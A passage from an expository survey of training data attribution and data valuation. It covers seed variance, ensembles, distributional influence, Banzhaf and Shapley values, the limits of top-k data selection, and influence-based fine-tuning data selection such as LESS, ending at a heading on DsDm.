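A better attribution method can lower the reducible part, which is zero when the prediction equals the average output. The irreducible part is the variance between seeds, which is the same for every method. In the table, the best single prediction for models trained without the example is 60%, but the four actual results differ from it by 18 to 30 points.

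Fixing the seed removes the irreducible part of the error. The starting parameters and the order of the data are then the same in every run, so f(**w**) has a single value for any given weights, which is also its average. Any remaining error comes from the prediction. MAGIC makes its nearly perfect predictions in this setting. To remove an example without changing anything else, MAGIC sets its weight to zero and leaves each batch as it was.

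However, a prediction for one fixed seed may not hold for another. In the table, a perfect prediction for seed 1 would have the wrong sign for seed 2. To predict the average across seeds, someone could make fixed-seed predictions for many seeds and average them. With MAGIC, this multiplies an already large amount of computation by the number of seeds.

### Averaging over an ensemble

Most researchers instead average scores from a faster method over an ensemble of independently trained models. If $\tau_e(z)$ is the score of example z from model e, the ensemble's score is

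$$\bar\tau(z)=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\tau_e(z).$$

With E independent models, the variance of the noise falls to 1/E of its original value, and its standard deviation to 1/√E. Let C be the variance of the noise in one set of predictions divided by the variance of the signal. By the formula of Vary and colleagues, the correlation with the true outputs is then

$$\rho_E=\frac{\rho_\infty}{\sqrt{1+C/E}},$$

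where $\rho_\infty$ is the correlation that an unlimited ensemble would reach. If C is 4, a single model gives 45% of that correlation, four models give 71%, 16 give 89% and 100 give 98%. The first few models therefore help most. No ensemble can exceed $\rho_\infty$, because averaging leaves any error that all the models share.

Park and colleagues tested TRAK with ensembles of 1 to 100 models on a two-category version of CIFAR-10. With a single model, TRAK had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of only 0.096, which was still higher than the scores of the earlier gradient-based methods in their comparison. Larger ensembles scored much higher.

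Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, divide the resources an ensemble needs into those for training the models, computing scores from them and storing their parameters. All three grow in proportion to the number of models. Training is the largest obstacle, since an ensemble of ten requires training the same model ten times.

Two methods get more ensemble members from each trained model. One uses dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to make several altered copies without any more training. The other makes copies by briefly fine-tuning a small set of added parameters (LoRA). Compared with independent ensembles of similar accuracy, these methods reduced training time by up to 80%, scoring time by up to 60% and storage by up to 80%. The tests used image classifiers and a model that generates music, each trained on 5,000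 examples.

Altered copies cannot fully replace independent models, because copies of one model share whatever is peculiar to its seed. Suppose the noise in a score has one part that depends on the trained model, with variance $\sigma_a^2$, and another that depends on the copy, with variance $\sigma_b^2$. With I trained models and D copies of each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{ID}.$$

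Adding copies reduces only the second term. Deng and colleagues also allow several independently trained models, each with several copies, which reduces both terms.

### Changes in the whole distribution

An average cannot show whether an example makes training more or less predictable, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues define distributional influence as the difference between the distribution of outputs from models trained with the example and the distribution from models trained without it. They suggest three ways to measure this difference, and the table shows all three for the four-seed example.

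| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean influence | Average with the example minus average without it | 0 |
| Variance influence | Variance without the example minus variance with it | 600 |
| Wasserstein influence | How far the outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other | 23.4 points |

The Wasserstein distance here is the square root of the average squared gap between paired outcomes, where both lists are sorted and paired in order: 58 with 32, 60 with 40, 60 with 78 and 62 with 90. It responds to a change in the distribution's average, spread or shape.

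Mlodozeniec and colleagues repeatedly fitted a curve to a set of artificial data points, using a different seed each time. Point 30 was the most influential when judged by the mean prediction at one test position, but point 31 was the most influential when judged by Wasserstein distance. Removing point 31 changed the mean prediction only modestly but made the predictions of different models spread much more widely, and an ordinary influence score would have missed most of this effect.

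They also compared the three measures by retraining without a random tenth of the data. They did this for 20 such subsets, with 50 seeds each, and ranked the subsets by influence. The table gives the total number of places by which two rankings differed. The maximum is 200, and unrelated rankings would differ by 133 on average.

| Task | Mean and Wasserstein | Mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the strength of concrete | 27.4 | 129.7 |
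| Classifying handwritten digits | 32.2 | 106.3 |

On the concrete dataset, the subsets that most changed the average were almost unrelated to those that most changed the variance. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because a variance estimated from 50 seeds has a standard error of about 20% if the outputs are normally distributed.

The ordinary LDS measures only how well a method predicts mean influence. Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend a version based on Wasserstein distance, which can reveal differences between methods that the ordinary score misses. In their tests, unrolling was the only method that predicted changes in variance well.

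To estimate these effects without retraining on the reduced data, they train models on the full data with many seeds. For each model, they use unrolling to predict how its output would have changed without the example. The original and predicted outputs then serve as samples from the two distributions.

The same approach helps to explain why influence scores often fail leave-one-out tests. In the concrete task, predictions for removing a single example had almost no correlation with the outputs of individual retrained models. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged the outputs over seeds, the correlation rose, approaching 90% with hundreds of seeds per example, even though the retrained models did not share seeds with the originals. The method could predict the effects of removing an example, but those effects were tiny compared with the noise between seeds. This was a small network trained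 for 580 steps, so the result does not show that the same would hold for a large language model.

Tailor and colleagues also score data by its effect on uncertainty, but they estimate uncertainty by approximating a single trained network with a statistical model called a Gaussian process, rather than by measuring the spread between seeds. This uncertainty does not depend on the training labels.

### Influence functions as a limit of unrolling

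The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single lowest point. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that unrolling can give the same formula without that assumption.

Suppose that removing an example would shift the parameters by r/n, where n is the number of training examples. If each step uses the full dataset, unrolling updates r by the rule

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\eta_t g_t,$$

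where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the average loss and $g_t$ is the example's gradient. Once the parameters settle, r stops changing only when Hr = g. If H has an inverse, this gives

$$r=H^{-1}g,$$

which is the influence function's estimate.

The argument uses only the curvature around the point where a run settles, so it still holds when different runs settle in different places. Shifting each model's parameters by the amount estimated for that model gives an approximate sample of the models that training without the example would produce. Influence functions can therefore estimate how removing the example changes the distribution of trained models, as well as how it changes a single model.

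The full theorem covers training with random batches. It also allows for flat directions, in which H has no inverse. There, the limit is the influence function for the curved directions plus an unknown part along the flat ones, which can depend on the history of the run. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and change smoothly as the parameters move.
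- The learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite.
- The parameters and r stay bounded, and the run approaches a local minimum, not a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction.
- At the minimum, the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions. Otherwise r would grow without limit.
- The nonzero curvatures at the minima do not get arbitrarily close to zero.
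- Near the minima, gradient descent with very small steps converges quickly from every starting point.

These conditions are weaker than requiring a single minimum, but they still require training to continue until it settles, and developers often stop well before that. The theorem describes the effect of a very small change in an example's weight, so removing one or more examples entirely adds further error.

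In tests on the concrete data, the predictions of influence functions and unrolling converged as training went on, reaching a correlation of about 90%. They agreed more closely at smaller learning rates, and the flat directions hardly affected the predicted outputs.

A second theorem gives a similar result when the final parameters follow a Boltzmann distribution, in which parameters with a lower loss are exponentially more likely. As this distribution narrows around the lowest loss, influence functions give the best first-order shift from the distribution before an example is removed to the one after. Among other conditions, the theorem requires all the lowest-loss parameters to have the same loss on the removed example.

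### The Banzhaf value and noisy utilities

Data values have the same problem, because a subset's utility depends on the accuracy of the model trained on it, which varies with the seed. The natural solution is to define utility as average performance over seeds, but measuring this takes several training runs per subset. Wang and Jia instead asked which semivalue gives the most reliable rankings when the utilities are noisy.

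They compare pairs of examples with a clear difference in worth. An example i is distinguishable from j if, for every subset size, adding i raises utility by at least τ more on average than adding j. A semivalue's safety margin is the smallest change to the utilities that could reverse the order of some such pair. They measure the change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each subset's utility.

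Leave-one-out has a small margin because its comparison of i and j depends on only two utilities: the full dataset without j and the full dataset without i. Errors in those two can reverse the order. For the Banzhaf value, the difference between i and j is the average of

$$U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S\cup\{j\})$$

over every subset S that contains neither. The errors would have to push a huge number of utilities in the wrong direction. The Shapley value also uses every subset, but it gives much more weight to each very small or very large one, so errors in those few do more damage. Equal weights leave no such weak point, and Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues.

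The table gives the margins implied by their formulas, as multiples of the leave-one-out margin.

| Number of examples | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5.8 | 16 |
| 20 | 1 | 13 | 512 |
| 100 | 1 | 70 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |

The margin for 100 examples is enormous, but the total error also grows with the number of subsets. If every utility has an error of about the same size, the total error grows in proportion to $2^{n/2}$, as does the Banzhaf margin. The Banzhaf value can therefore tolerate about the same error per subset for a dataset of any size, while the other two tolerate less as the dataset grows.

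### Reusing every trained model

The Banzhaf value also has an efficient estimator. Wang and Jia draw random subsets, including each example with probability 1/2, and train a model on each subset. The estimated value of an example is the average utility of the subsets that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't.

In the three-number model, the eight possible subsets have these utilities:

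| Subset | Utility | Subset | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 and 2 | 8.25 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 and 6 | 12.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 and 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 1, 2 and 6 | 12 |

The average utility is 10.5625 for the four subsets with the 6 and 6.0625 for the four without it, so the Banzhaf value of the 6 is 4.5. The same eight utilities also determine the values of the 1 and the 2. With a larger dataset, every trained model likewise contributes to the estimate for every example. Estimating each example's value from its own separate subsets would take about n times as many models for the same guaranteed accuracy.

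When Wang and Jia repeatedly measured data values on CIFAR-10, Banzhaf values had an average rank correlation of 0.856 between seeds, while Shapley values and leave-one-out effects had almost no correlation. The 0.856 figure comes from 20 images, five of which were mislabeled.

Some of this advantage may come from reusing the models and not from the Banzhaf value itself. Suppose someone values n examples by training m models whose utilities have independent noise with variance σ². The Banzhaf estimate for each example is the difference between two averages of about m/2 utilities each, so its noise variance is about 4σ²/m. Estimating Shapley values from random orders takes about n models per order, so m models cover only m/n orders. Each order gives one marginal contribution per example, with a noise variance of 2σ², so the average has a variance of 2nσ²/m. That is n/2 times the variance of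 the Banzhaf estimate, or a thousand times with 2,000 examples.

### Noise that is not the worst case

The safety margin protects against any pattern of errors, including one that an adversary designs to reverse the ranking. Wang and Jia defend this choice by arguing that the actual noise is hard to describe, but they recognise that it may be too pessimistic when the source of the noise is known.

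Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, show that a weighted Banzhaf value can be more stable than the ordinary one when the noise has a known structure. A weighted Banzhaf value is the $V_i(t)$ from an earlier section, the average marginal contribution of example $i$ when every other example is present with probability $t$, and the ordinary Banzhaf value is the case where $t$ is 1/2. Wang and Jia had stated that only the ordinary Banzhaf value allows full reuse of the trained models, but Li and Yu extended the estimator to other values of $t$ by including each example with probability $t$.

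In their noise model, each example has one random number for when it is absent from a subset and another for when it is present. The noise in a subset's utility is the product of these numbers over all the examples. If the two numbers have variances $v_0$ and $v_1$ and covariance c, then the semivalue with the least worst-case uncertainty is the weighted Banzhaf value with

$$t^*=\frac{v_0-c}{v_0+v_1-2c},$$

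provided that c is smaller than both variances. When the variances are equal, t* is 1/2. If $v_0$ is 1.5, $v_1$ is 0.5 and c is 0, then t* is 0.75. Larger subsets are less noisy in that case, so the best value gives them more weight.

Li and Yu tested this formula on two tasks with ten training examples each, fitting the noise model to real variation between seeds. The fitted t* was 0.53 on both tasks, which gives a value close to the ordinary Banzhaf value, and it did produce the most stable rankings.

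They then measured ranking stability on 20 larger datasets, most with 1,000 training examples, using 21 values of t. The table shows five of the results, each an average rank correlation between ten seeds.

| Dataset | Most stable t | Correlation at that t | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.011 |
| 2dplanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.256 |
| gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.063 |
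| letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.197 |
| phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.325 |

The ordinary Banzhaf value was more stable than the Shapley value on all 20 datasets, but it was the most stable weighted Banzhaf value only on "letter". On "phoneme", a version of Beta Shapley, at 0.601, was also slightly more stable than the ordinary Banzhaf value. These results are consistent with Wang and Jia's theorem, which covers the worst possible noise, not the noise in any particular dataset.

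Li and Yu report the best of 21 weights for each dataset. This favours the weighted values, because someone with a new dataset would not know which t to choose. They also gave each estimator 400,000 utility evaluations and estimated the Shapley value from random orders of the data. For the 2,000 MNIST images, that allows only 200 orders, so sampling error probably explains much of the Shapley value's poor result.

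A stable ranking is not necessarily useful. Li and Yu gave wrong labels to 20% of the examples and tried to find them by looking for the lowest values. On "2dplanes", the most stable weight was 0.80, but the best weight for finding wrong labels was 0.05, with an F1 score of 0.609. The Shapley value scored 0.412, higher than the ordinary Banzhaf value's 0.346, even though the Shapley ranking was far less stable. In Wang and Jia's test for wrong labels, the Banzhaf value did best on only six of 13 datasets.

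### Choosing a target

A developer who wants to know why a deployed model made a particular mistake needs the fixed-seed effect. An average over other seeds could hide the cause, as in the four-seed example, where removing one training example changes every model but leaves the average the same. Measuring the fixed-seed effect exactly requires a record of the original run, including its starting parameters and data order. If the developer plans to remove data and retrain with a new seed, the average becomes relevant, because the fix has to work for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

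The average is also the natural target when choosing data for a future run. But a developer who can train only once may also care about the spread. In the four-seed example, the training example looks worthless based on its average effect, but keeping it almost guarantees a result near 60%, while dropping it risks a result of 32%.

There is a different reason to use the average when paying contributors, who have no control over the seed. A payment based on one run would depend partly on luck, and a buyer who could choose among several runs could influence who gets paid. Using average performance as the utility avoids both problems. Because every semivalue is linear in the utility, the result equals the average of the values from separate seeds. A contributor could still object that the buyer earns money from one actual model, which their data may have helped more than average.

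Scores used to set payments need to be accurate as well as stable. A method that undervalues the same contributor's data on every seed will underpay that contributor every time.

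## Do the highest-valued examples make the best training set?

The highest-valued examples often don't make the best training set, even when every value is exact. Top-k selection trains a model on the k examples with the highest individual values, but one number per example can't show which examples duplicate each other and which work well together. Two near-identical photographs may both have high values, although a model trained on one gains little from the other.

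### Two games with the same values

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that this lost information can make Shapley values useless for comparing training sets. They illustrate this with two games. One is the three-client game from an earlier section, in which clients 1 and 2 hold the same data. In the other, every client holds different data and adds 1/3 to the value of any group it joins.

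| Clients taking part | Worth if clients 1 and 2 hold the same data | Worth if all clients hold different data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both games, yet clients 1 and 3 together are worth 1 in the first game and 2/3 in the second. A buyer who can afford two clients and sees only the Shapley values has no reason to prefer one pair over another. In the first game, a buyer who chooses at random gets the one bad pair a third of the time.

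Groups that contain exactly one of clients 1 and 2 are worth 1/3 more in the first game than in the second, and all other groups are worth the same in both. In a random joining order, whichever of these two clients arrives first raises the difference between the games by 1/3, and the other lowers it by 1/3. Each client is equally likely to be first, so these effects cancel on average and its Shapley value is the same in both games. Larger games have many patterns like this, and adding any nonzero multiple of one changes the utilities without changing the Shapley values.

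Wang and colleagues used such patterns to prove a limit on any test that sees only the Shapley values and decides which of two different subsets, A and B, is better. The result holds when neither subset is empty or the full dataset. The test has a lowest chance of being right over all utility functions for which A is at least as good, and another over all those for which B is better. These two chances add up to at most 1, the total a coin toss achieves.

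The same result holds for Banzhaf values and leave-one-out effects. Leave-one-out effects can distinguish the two games in the table, but not some other pairs.

This is a worst-case result over all possible utility functions, including many that no real model would produce. It also applies only to someone who sees nothing but the values. A buyer who inspected the data could notice that clients 1 and 2 hold the same records.

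### What duplicates cost

In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) calculated how much top-k selection loses in a simple model of redundancy. The data consist of r equal groups of interchangeable examples. The model learns everything about a group from one example, and each group missing from the training set adds the same amount to the loss.

If each group has at least two examples, every leave-one-out effect is zero and all the Shapley values are equal. Top-k selection then has to break ties at random, so it is the same as random selection. With large groups, k random examples cover an average of about

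$$r\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)^k\right)$$

groups. Someone who picks from a new group each time covers k groups, or all r if k is larger.

With ten groups, ten random examples cover about 6.5 groups on average instead of all ten. The shortfall is smaller with far fewer or far more examples. Two random examples cover an average of 1.9 groups, and 30 cover 9.6.

Unequal scores can make the problem worse, because the highest-scoring examples may all belong to a few groups. Bai and Zhi tested this by selecting ten examples from artificial data with ten categories. The examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 categories on average and gave 61.5% accuracy, about the same as random selection at 60.1%. A method designed to spread out its selections covered 9.7 categories and reached 89.5%.

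High scores do not always cluster in this way. When groups differ in size, selecting examples by a score that favours rare ones can cover more groups than selecting at random.

### When top-k selection works

Wang and colleagues also give two conditions under which choosing by Shapley value is optimal.

The first is a clear mix of good and bad data. Suppose there are k good examples, and replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the utility, whatever else is in the subset. The good examples then have the highest Shapley values. They are also the best set of size k, because a series of such replacements turns any other set of that size into this one. This is guaranteed only for sets of size k. If there is room for only half the good examples, selecting the highest-valued ones may still choose duplicates.

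The second condition is that the utility is a monotone transformation of a sum:

$$U(S)=f\Bigl(w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i\Bigr).$$

Here each example has a fixed weight $w_i$, and f is any non-decreasing function. Swapping an example for one with a larger weight never lowers the utility, so the Shapley values follow the order of the weights, and top-k selection is optimal for every k.

One case that fits is a classifier that adds up weighted votes from its training examples, when the utility is whether it gets a single validation case right. The function f then steps from 0 to 1 where the votes for the right answer become enough to win.

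No set of weights fits the game with duplicate clients. Client 1 would need a larger weight than client 3 because it is worth more alone, but a smaller one because it adds less to a group that already contains client 2. Accuracy over a whole validation set often has the same problem, because an example's votes may help with some cases and hurt others.

Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, give a condition for approximate success. They consider utilities that never fall when data are added and that have diminishing returns, so an example adds less to a larger set. The curvature c measures how strong this effect is:

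$$c=1-\min_i\frac{U(N)-U(N\setminus\{i\})}{U(\{i\})},$$

where N is the full dataset and the utility of having no data is zero. The k examples with the highest Shapley values have at least (1 − c)² of the utility of the best set of that size. That is 81% if c is 0.1, but only 25% if c is 0.5. An exact duplicate adds nothing to the full dataset, so c is 1 and the guarantee disappears.

### Clean and noisy data

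Earlier studies disagreed about whether Data Shapley selects better data than random selection does. Wang and colleagues suspected that data quality explained much of the disagreement, so they tested the same datasets with and without deliberate labelling errors.

They used 200 training examples from each dataset and logistic regression as the main model. For each selection size, they compared top-k selection with the average and the best of 50,000 random subsets. With clean labels, top-k selection was at most slightly better than the average random subset, and sometimes worse, and it was far below the best one. With many wrong labels, it matched or beat the best random subset. Small neural networks gave similar results.

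These results fit the first condition for success. Values are good at separating harmful examples from useful ones, but much worse at choosing among useful ones. A study that adds wrong labels to its data can therefore make Data Shapley look like a better selection method than it would be on cleaned data.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on the same validation data they had used to compute the values, which gave the selected sets an advantage. The poor results on clean data are more convincing because they occurred despite this advantage.

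Wang and colleagues also looked for a way to predict whether top-k selection would work. Estimating Shapley values already requires the utilities of many subsets, so they reused those utilities to fit a monotone transformation of a sum. They tried this on 200 versions of each dataset, with up to half the labels flipped. Top-k selection usually did well when the fit was close, but its results varied widely when the fit was poor, because a utility function of this form is sufficient for success but not necessary. The quality of the fit was less useful for comparing datasets from different fields.

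### Separate values for each validation example

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* introduced NASH, which computes a training example's Shapley value separately for each validation case. This keeps information that averaging over the validation set discards. It needs no extra training, because the models trained to measure each subset's overall accuracy can also be checked on individual validation cases.

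The method assumes that each training example consistently helps or harms the model on a given validation case, though it may often have no effect. In a test with logistic regression, violations of this assumption made up at most 0.16% of the sampled marginal contributions for any training example. That figure probably makes the assumption look more accurate than it is, since contributions of zero count as consistent.

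Under this assumption, a high total value for a case makes a correct prediction likely. Once the total is high enough, more value for that case is of little use. Let $\phi_i(v)$ be the value of training example i for validation case v. NASH looks for the set M of the required size that maximises

$$\sum_v\left[1-\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{i\in M}\phi_i(v)\Bigr)\right].$$

The exponential gives each case diminishing returns, and λ controls how quickly they set in. Without the exponential, the method would add up ordinary Shapley values and choose the same examples as top-k selection.

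The algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute a value for every pair of training example and validation case.
2. Start with an empty set and add the example that raises the total most.
3. Recalculate the gains and repeat until the set is full.

The game with duplicate clients shows how this helps. Suppose the validation set has three equal parts, A, B and C. Clients 1 and 2 each hold the data needed for A and B, and client 3 holds the data needed for C. The last two columns give each client's gain when λ is 2.

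| Client | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C | Average value | Gain as first choice | Gain after client 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.26 | – |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1.26 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

NASH first chooses client 1 or client 2, either of which is better alone than client 3. It then chooses client 3, which completes a pair worth 1. Any positive λ gives the same result.

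If none of the values is negative, this step-by-step procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible total. The guarantee applies to the formula above, not to the accuracy of the trained model. It doesn't hold when some values are negative, but in one experiment most of the problem came from harmful examples, which the procedure would be unlikely to choose.

The experiments covered logistic regression on small datasets and fine-tuned language models. On data without added errors, NASH beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size in the main comparisons. Data Shapley improved when the researchers added wrong labels, but NASH stayed ahead. NASH also improved selection with Banzhaf values and several versions of Beta Shapley. The Beta Shapley version that gives most weight to large subsets still did badly, possibly because marginal contributions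 to large subsets are noisy.

These comparisons use validation accuracy. NASH fits its choices to individual validation cases, so some of its lead may not carry over to new cases. The method also needs a large table of values. Choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training examples took 53 seconds with 5,000 validation cases, but that time excludes computing the 100 million values in the table.

### Adding interactions to influence functions

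Top-k selection with influence functions has the same weakness, because it estimates a group's effect as the sum of its members' separate effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples.

Heo and colleagues keep the usual estimate of how an example shifts the parameters, but approximate the measured loss f with a curve instead of a straight line. Let $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$, where H is the Hessian of the training loss, and let $H_f$ be the Hessian of f. For a model trained on N examples, the estimated effect of adding a group S is

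$$-\frac{1}{N}\nabla f^{\top}\sum_{i\in S}u_i+\frac{1}{2N^2}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}u_i^{\top}H_f u_j.$$

The first term is the usual sum of influences. The second is usually positive for two examples that shift the model in similar directions, so together they lower the loss by less than the sum. In logistic regression, similar examples with the same label are redundant in this way, while similar examples with different labels lower the loss by more than the sum because they help locate the boundary between categories.

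In the three-number model, the ordinary influence estimates predict that removing both the 1 and the 2 will lower the average validation loss by 1. Adding the pairwise term raises the prediction by 1, to no change, but the loss actually rises by 6. The remaining error comes from the estimated parameter shift, which is 1 when the true shift is 3, and accounting for the loss's curvature can't correct it.

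Heo and colleagues tested the estimates by removing groups of similar examples, typically 400 at a time, and retraining the model. They chose such groups because ordinary influence estimates work badly on them. The new term improved the estimates' rank correlation with the true effects in all six combinations of dataset and model, by as much as 0.67.

One way to account for interactions between examples is to select them one at a time and update the scores after each choice. A candidate's score combines its ordinary influence with a penalty for overlap with the examples already chosen. The experiments used small networks that classified handwritten digits and clothing, with 5,000 candidate images for each task. Ordinary top-k influence selection did worse than random selection, and its smaller subsets of digits came from only a few categories. Selection with the overlap penalty covered the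 categories about as evenly as random selection and gave a lower test loss than the other methods on both tasks.

The formula does not fully explain this success. It estimates the effect of giving extra weight to some examples in a model trained on all the candidates, but the experiment trained a new model on the chosen examples alone. The results also held for a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its average score over seven tasks was 66.9 when the selection accounted for interactions, 57.3 with ordinary influence and 63.0 with random selection.

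### Greedy and diversity-based selection

NASH and interaction-aware influence are versions of greedy selection that need less computation. Greedy selection repeatedly adds whichever example improves the utility most. Done directly, it trains a new model for every remaining candidate at every step, so choosing 100 of 1,000 examples would take 95,050 training runs. Chi and colleagues also avoid this by running greedy selection on a simpler substitute for the utility, designed to keep its diminishing returns.

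Greedy selection can miss the best set even with exact utilities, because it never reverses a choice. In the three-number model, it starts with the 2, the best single example, and then adds the 6, which gives an average loss of 2.5. Choosing the 1 and the 6 would have given a loss of 2.25.

Diversity-based methods don't need a utility function or data values. Facility location, for example, chooses examples so that every candidate is similar to at least one chosen example. Bai and Zhi compared it with Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour classifier. They used features from a pretrained image model and selected an average of one example per category.

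| Selection method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Categories covered (of 10) | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Categories covered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.1% | 6.3 | 26.5% | 64.0 |
| Highest Shapley values | 43.3% | 5.3 | 24.5% | 60.3 |
| Highest Shapley values within each category | 68.2% | 10.0 | 36.3% | 100.0 |
| Facility location | 77.9% | 9.0 | 39.1% | 76.7 |

Taking an equal number of examples from each category repaired much of the damage without changing the values. A simpler score, based on how typical an example is of its category, did better still. With equal numbers per category, it beat facility location by 8 to 17 percentage points on three of four datasets and tied on the fourth. But balancing categories requires labels and does not prevent duplicates within a category. Facility location without labels beat random selection by 8 to 20 points on three datasets with about 100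 categories each.

A method that selects only for diversity may include mislabelled or damaged examples, because it does not measure quality. It can also miss important subgroups if the model's features do not separate them. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* adds that a diverse training set can be harmful when the task is narrow and only some kinds of data are useful.

Some methods therefore combine the two approaches. *ViCoR* (2026), which selects medical data containing images and text, first shortlists examples by their individual scores. It then builds the training set one example at a time, weighing each candidate's score against its similarity to the examples already chosen.

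Learning more about interactions does not guarantee a better training set, though. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* tested several models of how 12 groups of training data interact, then used them to choose four groups. The paper's own method was better at discovering the interactions, but it did not consistently choose better training sets than simpler models that also included interactions.

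## Does influence-based selection improve language models?

Influence-based selection can improve language models, but its gains vary widely between studies. The two best-known methods, LESS and DsDm, clearly outperformed random selection in their original tests. Later comparisons found smaller gains or none, and simple text searches or quality classifiers often did as well with much less computation.

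### From candidate pool to trained model

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Collect a large pool of candidate texts and a much smaller set of target examples that represent the desired ability.
2. Compute a gradient for every candidate and every target example, using a partly trained model.
3. Score each candidate by its estimated effect on the loss on the target examples.
4. Train the final model on the highest-scoring candidates.

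Developers can select data for pretraining, in which a model learns from billions of words of general text, or for fine-tuning, a much shorter stage that adapts it to particular uses. Pretraining pools are so large that scoring them takes a lot of computation. Target examples are also harder to choose for pretraining, because the model must learn many tasks. Fine-tuning often focuses on a single task, so examples of that task can serve as the target.

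Developers can select data once, before the final training run (offline selection), or repeatedly during it (online selection). Offline scores can be reused, but they can go out of date as the model changes. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes a method that selects repeatedly because the initial scores become worse at predicting how much the loss actually falls.

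### Selecting fine-tuning data with LESS

In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) selected data for instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. They chose the best 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of three benchmarks separately. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with 285 target examples), TyDiQA (questions about passages in nine languages, with 9 target examples) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks, with 69 target examples).

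Their score adapts TracIn, which adds up products of gradients over several checkpoints. For a candidate z and a target example z′, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\eta_i\,\cos\bigl(\nabla L(z',\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\bigr).$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters after the ith pass through the data, and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that pass. LESS uses Γ, the update that the Adam optimiser would make in response to the candidate, whereas TracIn would use the candidate's plain gradient. The cosine ignores the lengths of the two vectors. Without the cosine, the score favours short responses, because long responses tend to have smaller average gradients. Xia and colleagues found that this made the selection markedly worse.

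The formula needs checkpoints from training on the selected data, but that training can't start until the data has been selected. LESS therefore takes its checkpoints from a warm-up run of four passes through a random 5% of the pool. Removing the warm-up eliminated nearly all the benefit. The average score over the three benchmarks fell from 49.3 to 46.2, compared with 46.0 for random selection.

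To save memory, LESS trains only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) and uses a random projection to shorten each gradient to 8,192 numbers. If a benchmark has several subtasks, LESS uses each example's highest score on any of them, so an example can be chosen for helping with just one.

The table shows the results, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Model | Benchmark | Random 5% | LESS 5% | All the data |
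|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 46.5 ± 0.5 | 50.2 ± 0.5 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | TyDiQA | 52.7 ± 0.4 | 56.2 ± 0.7 | 54.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | BBH | 38.9 ± 0.5 | 41.5 ± 0.6 | 43.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 53.4 ± 0.1 | 54.0 ± 0.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | TyDiQA | 53.0 ± 1.3 | 54.6 ± 0.3 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | BBH | 47.0 ± 1.6 | 50.6 ± 0.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 60.0 ± 0.1 | 61.8 ± 0.4 | 60.4 |
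| Mistral 7B | TyDiQA | 56.9 ± 0.2 | 60.3 ± 2.4 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B | BBH | 54.5 ± 0.1 | 56.0 ± 1.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in every comparison, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. On Llama 2 7B, it also beat three methods that choose data by shared words, short word sequences or the model's internal representations. For one Bengali question, two of those methods picked Bengali text from unrelated tasks, while LESS picked an English example of the same kind of question answering.

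LESS takes no less computation than training on the whole pool if the scores serve only one task. It needs a gradient for every candidate at four checkpoints, which takes about as much computation as four training passes over the whole pool. This step took 48 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Because the total computation is similar, the fairer comparison is with training on all the data, which LESS beat in five of the nine cases. Once the gradients are stored, selecting data for another task takes less than a minute.

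### Selecting pretraining data with DsDm

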